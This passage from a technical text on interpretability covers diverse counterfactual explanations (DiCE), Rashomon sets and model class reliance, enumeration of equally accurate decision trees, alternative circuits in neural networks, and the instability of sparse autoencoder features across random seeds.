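A minimal change names the features to alter, but someone who wants a different outcome also needs to know the new values. With continuous features, there are infinitely many possibilities, so the software has to select a few. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced DiCE for this purpose. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) presents it, DiCE chooses $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ for an input $x$ by minimising

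$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that do not produce the desired outcome $y$, the second penalises large changes, and the third rewards differences among the counterfactuals. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix that records how similar each pair is. For two counterfactuals a distance $D$ apart, with similarity $1/(1+D)$, it equals

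$$1-\frac{1}{(1+D)^2}$$

This is 0 for two identical counterfactuals and 0.75 for two at a distance of 1, and it approaches 1 as they move further apart. Mothilal and Tan give default weights of $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$.

The bank in the earlier example calculates 2 × income + savings and approves scores of 15 or more. An applicant with income 3 and savings 5 scores 11, four points short. The table compares three pairs of counterfactuals, each of which scores exactly 15. Distance is the sum of the changes, and the loss is taken as zero. A lower total is better.

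| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| income +2; the same again | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| income +2; income +1 and savings +2 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| income +2; savings +4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Without the diversity term, the highest-ranked pair would give the same advice twice. Adding the term makes the second pair rank highest, but both of its suggestions require a higher income. An applicant whose salary is fixed could use only the third pair, which would not rank highest until the diversity weight reached about 6.

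*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes diversity in feature values, as in DiCE, from diversity in actions, which gives people different things to do. Diversity in criteria means that each counterfactual strikes a different balance, for example between a small total change and few altered features. Of the 33 methods reviewed, 23 seek only diversity in feature values, although Laugel and colleagues argue that this kind of diversity does not directly address what users need. It is more useful for debugging, where it can show how the model behaves in different directions around the input.

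A simple way to get different actions is to find the closest counterfactual, forbid the change it uses, and search again. For the applicant, the first search returns "income +2". With income fixed, the second returns "savings +4". Several methods in the review exclude earlier results in this way. Others rely on a random search to produce different results each time, but those results may differ only slightly.

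Counterfactuals must also be feasible. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) gives an example with five ways for one person to reach a predicted income above $50,000, and notes that DiCE's users can prevent it from changing features such as race. Such restrictions make the advice more realistic but leave fewer distinct options. If the applicant's income cannot change, every counterfactual must raise savings by at least 4. By the formula above, "savings +4" and "savings +5" score better than "savings +4" twice (1.5 compared with 2.0), even though "savings +5" only requires more money than necessary.

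Later methods add more of these criteria to the formula. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines closeness, diversity and a small number of changes with a penalty for implausible cases. But Laugel and colleagues warn that a weighted sum can produce a compromise that satisfies none of the criteria well, and that users may not notice. When they combined closeness to the input and similarity to real data in different ways, the resulting counterfactuals were widely scattered. An alternative is to show several counterfactuals from the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. This helps only if people can see how the options differ. They can easily see that one option involves fewer changes, but not that it is closer to the training data.

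Asking for more counterfactuals also tends to produce repetition, and some of the results may not change the prediction. Mothilal and Tan report that at least 96% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the prediction on three datasets, but on the hospital admissions data the share fell to 68% in one setting. An analyst can easily find the failures by running the model on each counterfactual. A sensible approach is therefore to rule out impossible changes first, find the closest counterfactual that works, and then look for others that need different actions, stopping when the next one is too demanding to be useful. The analyst should also keep the rejected options, because choosing two or three from a long list can favour a particular account of the model.

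## Collecting explanations from many equally accurate models

A sufficient explanation or a counterfactual describes only one model, and another model may fit the same data equally well using different features. Someone who wants to learn about the data therefore needs explanations from all the equally accurate models.

### The Rashomon set and when to use it

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set by comparison with a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, such as a rule that a hospital already uses. Given a class of models $\mathcal F$, a loss $L$ that measures prediction error, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set is

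$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E\,L(f)\le \mathbb E\,L(f_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\}$$

Many analysts use the best model they can find as the reference. Some also set the tolerance to a percentage of that model's loss, as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) does.

These methods suit questions about the data or the task, such as whether a gene helps to predict a disease, or whether a bank could predict defaults without knowing applicants' ages. For such questions, no single trained model matters more than the other equally accurate ones.

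As the alarm example showed, collecting explanations from many models is the wrong approach for explaining a decision that one deployed model has already made. But if a bank's model refuses a loan that some equally accurate models would have approved, then, as Heilmann and colleagues argue, the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model and the applicant has grounds to contest it.

### Two identical features

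Suppose two thermometers always agree, so $x_1=x_2$ in every row of the data, and the outcome is their shared reading plus random noise. Every model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1+w_2=1$ then makes the same predictions. The weights could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2).

| Statement | True of every such model? |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ has a larger weight than $x_2$ | no: (0, 1) |
| $x_1$ has a positive weight | no: (−2, 3) |
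| The model uses at least one of the two features | yes |
| Raising both readings by 1 raises the prediction by 1 | yes |

More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the weights. Only cases in which the thermometers disagree could do that.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof of this pattern. If two features are interchangeable, swapping their roles in a good model produces another good model that ranks them in the opposite order. Any fixed ranking that puts one above the other is therefore wrong about one of the two models. A method can either match each model's ranking, which may change after retraining, or consistently report a tie. The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

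Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, and the size of the problem depends on the type of model. For gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, the basic theory predicts that one of two equally useful features can receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This ratio is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for 0.9, although the paper's empirical correction lowers these figures. For random forests, which average many separately trained trees, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

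### Model class reliance

To measure how much a model depends on a feature, Fisher and colleagues scramble the feature's values among the cases, so that it no longer carries any information about the outcome. Model reliance is the resulting loss divided by the original loss:

$$\text{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

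A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that its loss doubles without the feature's information. Model class reliance is the range of this number over the whole Rashomon set:

$$\left[\ \min_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}\text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}\text{MR}(f)\ \right]$$

If the minimum is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. If the maximum is low, analysts can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whichever good model they choose. A low minimum with a high maximum means that some good models rely heavily on the feature while others use it little or not at all.

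Suppose the thermometers' shared reading has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 0.5, and no weight is negative. With squared error, every model whose weights add up to 1 has a loss of 0.5. Scrambling $x_1$ adds $2w_1^2$ to the loss, so reliance on $x_1$ is $(0.5+2w_1^2)/0.5=1+4w_1^2$.

| What the analyst scrambles | Minimum reliance | Maximum reliance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 1 | 5 |
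| $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 5 | 5 |
| $x_1$, but only among cases with the same $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The first row does not settle how important $x_1$ is. The second shows that every good model relies heavily on the pair. The third gives what Fisher and colleagues call conditional model reliance, and shows that $x_1$ contains no information that $x_2$ lacks. All three results are exact, so an analyst who reported only the first would omit two firm conclusions. The results also depend on the class of models. If negative weights are allowed, the model with weights (3, −2) has a reliance of 37 on $x_1$, and reliance on $x_1$ has no upper limit.

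Fisher and colleagues also used the range to study COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending using a formula that is not public. They trained flexible models to predict the COMPAS scores and calculated how much the accurate ones relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This inference assumes that at least one accurate model relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS does. This requires less than knowing the formula, but nobody can check the assumption without access to COMPAS.

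### Three ways to build the set

The most complete method is to list every good model. According to *VAR* (2025), this is possible for decision trees and for generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature, but researchers have only incomplete samples for rule lists and neural networks. Even with only ten yes-or-no features and trees up to four questions deep, the list may contain more than a trillion trees.

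Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, present an algorithm, SORTD, that lists the trees from best to worst. A tree's cost is its share of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for each leaf, which is an endpoint where the tree gives its answer. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the best tree.
2. For each possible first question, keep a sorted list of subtrees for "yes" and another for "no".
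3. Combine the cheapest subtree from each list. If the "yes" subtrees cost 0.10 and 0.40 and the "no" subtrees cost 0.10 and 0.32, the cheapest tree costs 0.20.
4. Move one step down either list. The new options cost 0.42 and 0.50, so output the tree that costs 0.42 and keep the other in a queue.
5. Repeat, always taking the cheapest option among all first questions, until the list reaches the chosen tolerance or number of trees.

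An older algorithm, TreeFARMS, needs the tolerance in advance and returns the trees unsorted, so stopping it early may miss some of the best ones. SORTD was up to 100 times faster and can stop at any point with the best trees found so far. SORTD accepts only yes-or-no features, and deep trees or large datasets can still make a full list impractical.

A second method is to sample models by retraining. Heilmann and colleagues describe the usual procedure: train models from different random starting points, reject those outside the tolerance, and continue until enough remain. Variants that need less computation randomly switch off parts of a neural network or use the step-by-step structure of gradient boosting. Sampling works for any trainable model, but it may miss most of the models within the tolerance. Arslan and colleagues ran two standard tree-learning methods for a minute, training repeatedly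 on random samples of the data. SORTD found at least a hundred times as many good regression trees in the same time.

The third method avoids both listing and sampling by searching directly for the models with the lowest and highest reliance. Fisher and colleagues repeatedly minimise weighted sums of the original and scrambled losses. To see why this works, choose a weight $\gamma\ge 0$ and let $m$ be the smallest value that "scrambled loss + $\gamma$ × original loss" takes anywhere in the class. Every model's scrambled loss is then at least $m-\gamma$ × its original loss. Dividing by the original loss, which is at most $L_{\max}$ for a model in the Rashomon set, gives

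$$\text{MR}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{m}{L_{\max}}-\gamma$$

for every model in the set. Trying different values of $\gamma$ raises this lower bound as far as possible, and a negative weight on the scrambled loss gives an upper bound in a similar way. For linear models, each search is a quadratic optimisation problem, which is often manageable. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues left the calculation as an open problem.

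An analyst can show that every good model in the class relies on a feature by listing all the good models or by proving a bound on how much they rely on it. A sample of good models can only disprove this, if it includes one that does not rely on the feature.

### How the tolerance changes the answer

A wider tolerance includes more models, so the range of reliance stays the same or grows. In the thermometer example, a positive tolerance also includes models whose weights do not add up to exactly 1.

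| Tolerance | Highest loss allowed | Minimum reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.0 |

The last row includes a model that ignores both thermometers and always predicts 0. With a wide enough tolerance, no feature is necessary, so reporting the tolerance at which a conclusion fails is more informative than reporting the conclusion at one chosen tolerance.

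Arslan and colleagues note that users rarely know a suitable tolerance in advance, and suggest that a fixed number of top trees may be enough. On 29 datasets, they measured each feature's importance by how much worse the best trees became without it, using the top 10,000 trees as the standard. The top 100 trees gave a closely matching set of five most important features (a Jaccard index of at least 0.8) on 26 datasets, and the single best tree did so on 19. The full rankings matched less well. Kendall's tau was at least 0.7 on only 17 datasets for the top 100 trees and on five for the single best tree.

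This supports using 100 trees to find the most important features, but not to measure model class reliance, because a tree that does without a feature may be only the 5,000th best and so not among the 100.

### Accounting for different samples of data

A Rashomon set also depends on which cases happened to be in the dataset. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with 124 simulated cases. They bootstrapped 500 new datasets by drawing from these cases with replacement, then listed the good decision trees for each, which numbered from ten to more than 10,000. They measured reliance on a feature as the loss after scrambling it minus the original loss, so 0 means no reliance. Across the good trees, reliance on one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so an analyst would call the feature optional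 or essential depending on the resample.

Their solution is to record the whole distribution of importance instead of its two extremes. For each resample, they list the good models and calculate the share in which the importance of feature $j$ is at most $k$. They then average the shares over all $B$ resamples:

$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{good models in resample } b \text{ with importance of } j \text{ at most } k}{\text{all good models in resample } b}$$

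Each resample counts equally, however many models it contributes. Suppose one resample has 10 good models that all use a feature, and another has 10,000, of which 2,000 use it. The average share is (100% + 20%)/2 = 60%. Pooling the models would give about 20%, because nearly all of them come from the second resample.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on data generated from four known formulas. They calculated an interval for each feature's importance from one dataset, then checked it against the feature's importance under the true formula in 500 new datasets. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Each competing method had at least one feature for which it almost always missed the true value.

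The paper then applies the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells to find genes that predict a high level of viral RNA. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier study had linked to HIV, ranked first. Its importance was above 0 in 78.4% of good trees, averaged over 738 resamples. This supports the claim that most good trees use the gene, which is useful for deciding what to test in the laboratory. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that the gene is necessary for good models, because the range of reliance included 0 in 96.2% of the resamples. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them cannot show how much the result would vary between people.

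The percentage also depends on how the method counts models. Every good tree has equal weight within its resample, so if the model class contains many slight variations on one tree, that tree's features have more influence. The percentage is a share of models, not the probability that a gene affects HIV.

### Allowing for variables that nobody recorded

Even a complete set of models can miss a feature's true importance if the data lack an important variable. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips. Half the people are homeowners, and their outcome equals $x_1$. Everyone else's outcome equals $x_2$, but the data don't record who owns a home. The model "predict $x_1$" is right for every homeowner and for half of the others, so its error rate is 25%. The model "predict $x_2$" has the same error rate. Each model is the true rule for one group but not for the whole population.

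*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called UNIVERSE, first released in 2025. Fixing the missing variable at any one value turns the true rule into a model that uses only the recorded features. If each of these models has an error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ on the full dataset, a Rashomon set with that threshold contains all of them. The method finds a feature's lowest and highest importance across the models in the set, then widens that range to allow for sampling error and differences between the hidden groups.

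To test the method, the researchers divided each of four real datasets into two parts, gave each part its own decision rule, and hid which part each case came from. The ranges contained the true importance in more than 80% of trials, the target rate. But the researchers supplied the correct error threshold and allowance for group differences, both of which an analyst would have to guess in real use.

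The paper's credit example shows how much the result depends on the guess. The data cover 10,459 borrowers and include a risk score that banks often buy from an outside agency. The best trees have an error rate of 0.29, and every nearly optimal tree uses the score. If the threshold rises to 0.32, some trees don't use it. With this many borrowers, the margin of error is only about 0.01, so choosing the larger threshold means assuming that a missing variable, such as income, matters a great deal. The paper concludes that other features "could easily replace" the score. The calculation shows only that a replacement could exist, and a bank would still need to find one and test it.

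### Neural networks, where listing is impossible

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) sampled models that predict what a car will do, such as steer left, from the positions and movements of objects in a driving scene. They trained 100 gradient-boosting models and 116 graph neural networks, which process a scene as a network of related objects. With a tolerance of 5%, all 100 boosting models qualified as equally accurate, but only 32 of the neural networks did. The researchers then used SHAP to rank the features in each scene.

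Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, and is 1 if all the models rank the features identically. It averaged 0.32 for the boosting models and 0.07 for the neural networks. Random rankings from 32 models would average 1/32, or 0.03, so the networks agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The networks agreed much more on which feature was most important.

When Spieker and colleagues counted only correct predictions, W rose to 0.40 for the boosting models and 0.14 for the networks. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the chance level of W is 1 divided by the number of models, so it is higher if only a few models are correct about a scene.

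The two types of model disagreed to very different degrees on the same driving data, which suggests that the ambiguity is partly due to the type of model, although the paper describes it as inherent to the problem. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have more capacity than the task requires, and that their data cannot distinguish legitimate alternative reasons from spurious ones.

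Even if all 32 sampled networks relied on the distance to a pedestrian, up to 9% of acceptable training runs could still produce a network that did not (with 95% confidence). This figure covers only networks that this training procedure tends to produce. The Rashomon set also includes any good network that the procedure almost never reaches.

When retraining takes too much computation, an analyst can freeze most of a network and vary only its last layer, which is often a linear model. This makes it much easier to find the lowest and highest reliance on a feature. The results apply only to networks that share the frozen layers, not to those that a new training run might produce.

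### Fixing the concepts before training

Another approach is to limit how far explanations can vary before training begins. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs released in August 2026, does this for a language model called Steerling-8B. Guide Labs first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sport to narrow ones such as ranked-choice voting. The model must pass its internal activity through a layer built from these concepts before it produces a word. Its score for a possible word $y$ is then an exact sum:

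$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Training also hides random words from the model, so that removing a word to test its effect creates a kind of input the model has seen before.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents its approach as a response to the Rashomon effect. Retraining changes the model's internal numbers, but the concepts, the method of removing words and the formula stay the same. The extra layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

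The design makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree. One run might give a word a score of 4 by adding 3 from "football", 0.5 from "law" and a remainder of 0.5. Another might reach the same score with 0.5 from "football" and 3 from "law". The thermometers have the same problem, since naming $x_1$ and $x_2$ in advance does not determine their weights. Replacing them with a single concept, "temperature", would make the explanation stable but hide which thermometer the model uses, which matters only when the thermometers disagree, for example because one has broken.

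## Finding alternative circuits and features inside a neural network

A Rashomon set contains many models, but a single trained network can also contain several circuits that would each account for the same behaviour. Researchers have listed every candidate circuit in tiny networks. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of internal connections, too many to list every candidate, so there researchers search for alternatives instead.

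### How researchers find and test a circuit

A language model consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word position separately. Each component reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it. Researchers represent this as a graph, with an edge wherever one component can read an earlier one's output. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, and a circuit is a small subset of them.

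To find out whether a component matters, researchers use activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a normal input and save its internal activity. In a copying task, the input might be "A B C D … A B C", and the right continuation is D.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that lacks the information the behaviour depends on. Here, random words replace the second "A B C".
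3. Run it on the normal input again, but overwrite one component's activity with its activity from the corrupted run. If the answer gets worse, the model needed that component.

ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, applies this test to one edge after another and discards every edge that changes the output by less than a threshold. In the alarm with two smoke detectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, ACDC discards whichever detector it tests first, because the output does not change, and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit therefore omits a real cause.

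Either circuit passes the usual sufficiency test, in which researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. They can find the problem by ablating only that circuit, because the alarm still sounds without it. Backup heads in a language model can cause the same problem.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues avoided the limits of search by using networks small enough to check exhaustively. The XOR network with 85 perfect circuits has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They looked for explanations of this network in two directions.

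To go from circuit to algorithm, researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept as circuits those that computed XOR without error. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the neuron's activity was high when the gate's output was 1 and low when it was 0.

To go from algorithm to circuit, they started with a logical formula for XOR, such as "($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND NOT ($x_1$ AND $x_2$)", and searched for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they copied a neuron's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then made the same swap in the formula. The match was perfect if the network and the formula gave the same output for every pair of inputs.

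| Direction | Explanations of the XOR network | Median as hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit to algorithm | 85 circuits, with 536 interpretations each on average (45,543 in total) | from 38 to 910,000 |
| Algorithm to circuit | 2 formulas tested, both of which matched, in 159 places | from 8 to 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between a formula and a set of neurons. The circuit counts in the last column are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that used 70% or more of the network.

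But some of these explanations differ only trivially. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The first two are identical except for the output neuron, which computes "NOT $a$" in one and "$b$ AND NOT $a$" in the other, where $a$ and $b$ are the neurons that feed it. These gates give different results only when $a$ and $b$ are both 0, which never happens for any input. Two of the formulas that match this network also use the same neurons and differ only in whether high activity means "OR" or "not OR". Other differences are real. For example, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can supply the value of "$x_1$ OR $x_2$". The totals therefore exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, but there is still more than one.

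Networks seem to have alternative explanations partly because they have spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. Training the networks to a lower error did not remove the alternatives. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

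### Stricter criteria, or several acceptable explanations

One response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every component it leaves out. This would rule out an alarm circuit with only one detector, since the missing detector can also sound the alarm. They also suggest testing each explanation in several ways, as neuroscientists do.

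The other response is to accept several explanations if they all predict what the model will do and show how to change it. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over a popular method. One group of researchers objected that it can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, and its defenders replied that its explanations still allow people to predict and control the model.

Whether this is good enough depends on the planned interventions, as in the example of the alarm, where the reader knew of only one detector. An analyst who accepts several explanations should therefore list the interventions whose effects they all predict correctly, and test any new intervention before relying on it.

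### Different circuits for the same task in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds alternative circuits in GPT-2 by searching for one circuit, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The task was to choose between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. Each chose the right name every time when the researchers set all other edges to zero, yet the circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

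As the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They found a circuit with just three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that no edge is indispensable and that, unlike backup heads, these alternative circuits are part of how the model normally works.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. With the first circuit removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. So the second circuit does not simply do the task alongside the first. Either it depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the researchers also silence the edges that belong to neither circuit. Setting most of a network to zero creates a state that never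 occurs in normal use, and a search through 32,500 edges may find combinations that can do the task in that state but that the model doesn't normally use.

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different when found by ordinary searches also work differently. They used the copying task and varied only how common the words were, with four bands based on frequency in the training data and a control condition with a natural mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

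In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band had a Jaccard index of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. Changing the band therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than drawing new words from the same band and searching again. The gap was similarly small in the other models.

To compare what the circuits do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. Depending on the model, the other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as the band the edges came from, which suggests that these edges do little specialised work. Edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

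A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In the six models that used separate components for the two rules, the same procedure found differences in both structure and function.

The circuits have "the same function" only in a limited sense. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. They did not test for specialisation at particular word positions or inside a component.

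The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. Doing so raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

The two studies are compatible, although their models, tasks and ablations differ. Ordinary searches tend to return circuits that share a core, while a search that penalises overlap can find circuits with almost nothing in common. Analysts can repeat a search to see how much the circuit depends on it, or exclude a component and search again to test whether that component is indispensable.

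### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by showing that a group of neurons affects the model's answer. For example, the company Goodfire asked the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz (2026) examined how much of such a group is necessary in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using smaller models and new groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

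Each question needed two steps. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" means identifying Simba, then Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activity from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") into a run on the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

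| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Yavuz measured confidence as the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and the first-step answer. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the data and the questions differ between the two groups.

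Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, and the effects add up, as they roughly did in the study. Reversing a margin of 2 takes three neurons, so the group can be split into four separate sets that each reverse the answer. Reversing a margin of 7 takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must share at least four. A confident answer can therefore seem to have a unique cause only because the candidate group is too small to contain two separate sets.

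Another experiment in the study shows why the type of ablation matters. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with activity from questions about other capitals barely changed the margin. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about Paris or any other particular city. Comparing the 12 neurons only with random ones would not have revealed this.

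### Learned features that change with the random seed

Neurons are awkward units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i e_i$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one point, each $e_i$ is a direction in the same space, called a learned feature, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the $z_i$ are 0. People then describe each learned feature by the text that activates it, such as "percent signs".

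Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, though some researchers hoped they would produce the one true list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders on one layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to be as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between its direction and its partner's was at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

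Larger autoencoders had less overlap between seeds and may split one general feature into several specific ones. The overlap was higher after longer training and for an older type of autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across seeds among the known problems of sparse autoencoders.

Some features that appear in only one run are meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it would be active. Its closest match in the other run responded to something quite different. Anyone who trained only the other autoencoder might conclude that the model does not represent such citations separately.

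Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Masking stable features made the reconstruction much worse, but masking unstable ones changed it only slightly, even when four times as many were masked because they are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

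Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activity space in every run. For example, in three dimensions, one autoencoder might learn the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns a set that includes the diagonal (1, 1, 1). The diagonal has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis, so it would count as having no match, even though both sets cover the same space. In such a case, the region is a more reliable finding than any single direction within it. But the region in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so identifying it only slightly narrows down where the features lie.

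In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) tested two ways of combining several autoencoders to recover more features. The first was to train autoencoders from different seeds and average their reconstructions, which is equivalent to joining their lists of features. The second was to train each new autoencoder on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct, which avoids finding the same features again. They compared both with one larger autoencoder that had the same total number of features. In tests on three language models, combining autoencoders gave better reconstructions and more stable features. It could also improve performance on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in text.

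However, pooling does not produce a complete list of features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others, and the trend did not suggest that a moderate number of extra runs would bring this share close to zero.

Pooling can also be used to find the features that do not depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a pool and built a new autoencoder from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. During such training, some features drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions are useful too. Keeping only the common features suits an analyst who needs a result that others can reproduce, but a search for everything the model might represent should include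 the rare ones.

### Treating a circuit as an estimate

Researchers usually find a circuit from a limited set of example inputs. Circuit discovery averages each edge's effect on the output over these examples and keeps the edges that score highest, so different examples could produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit should come with a measure of uncertainty, like any other estimate from a sample.

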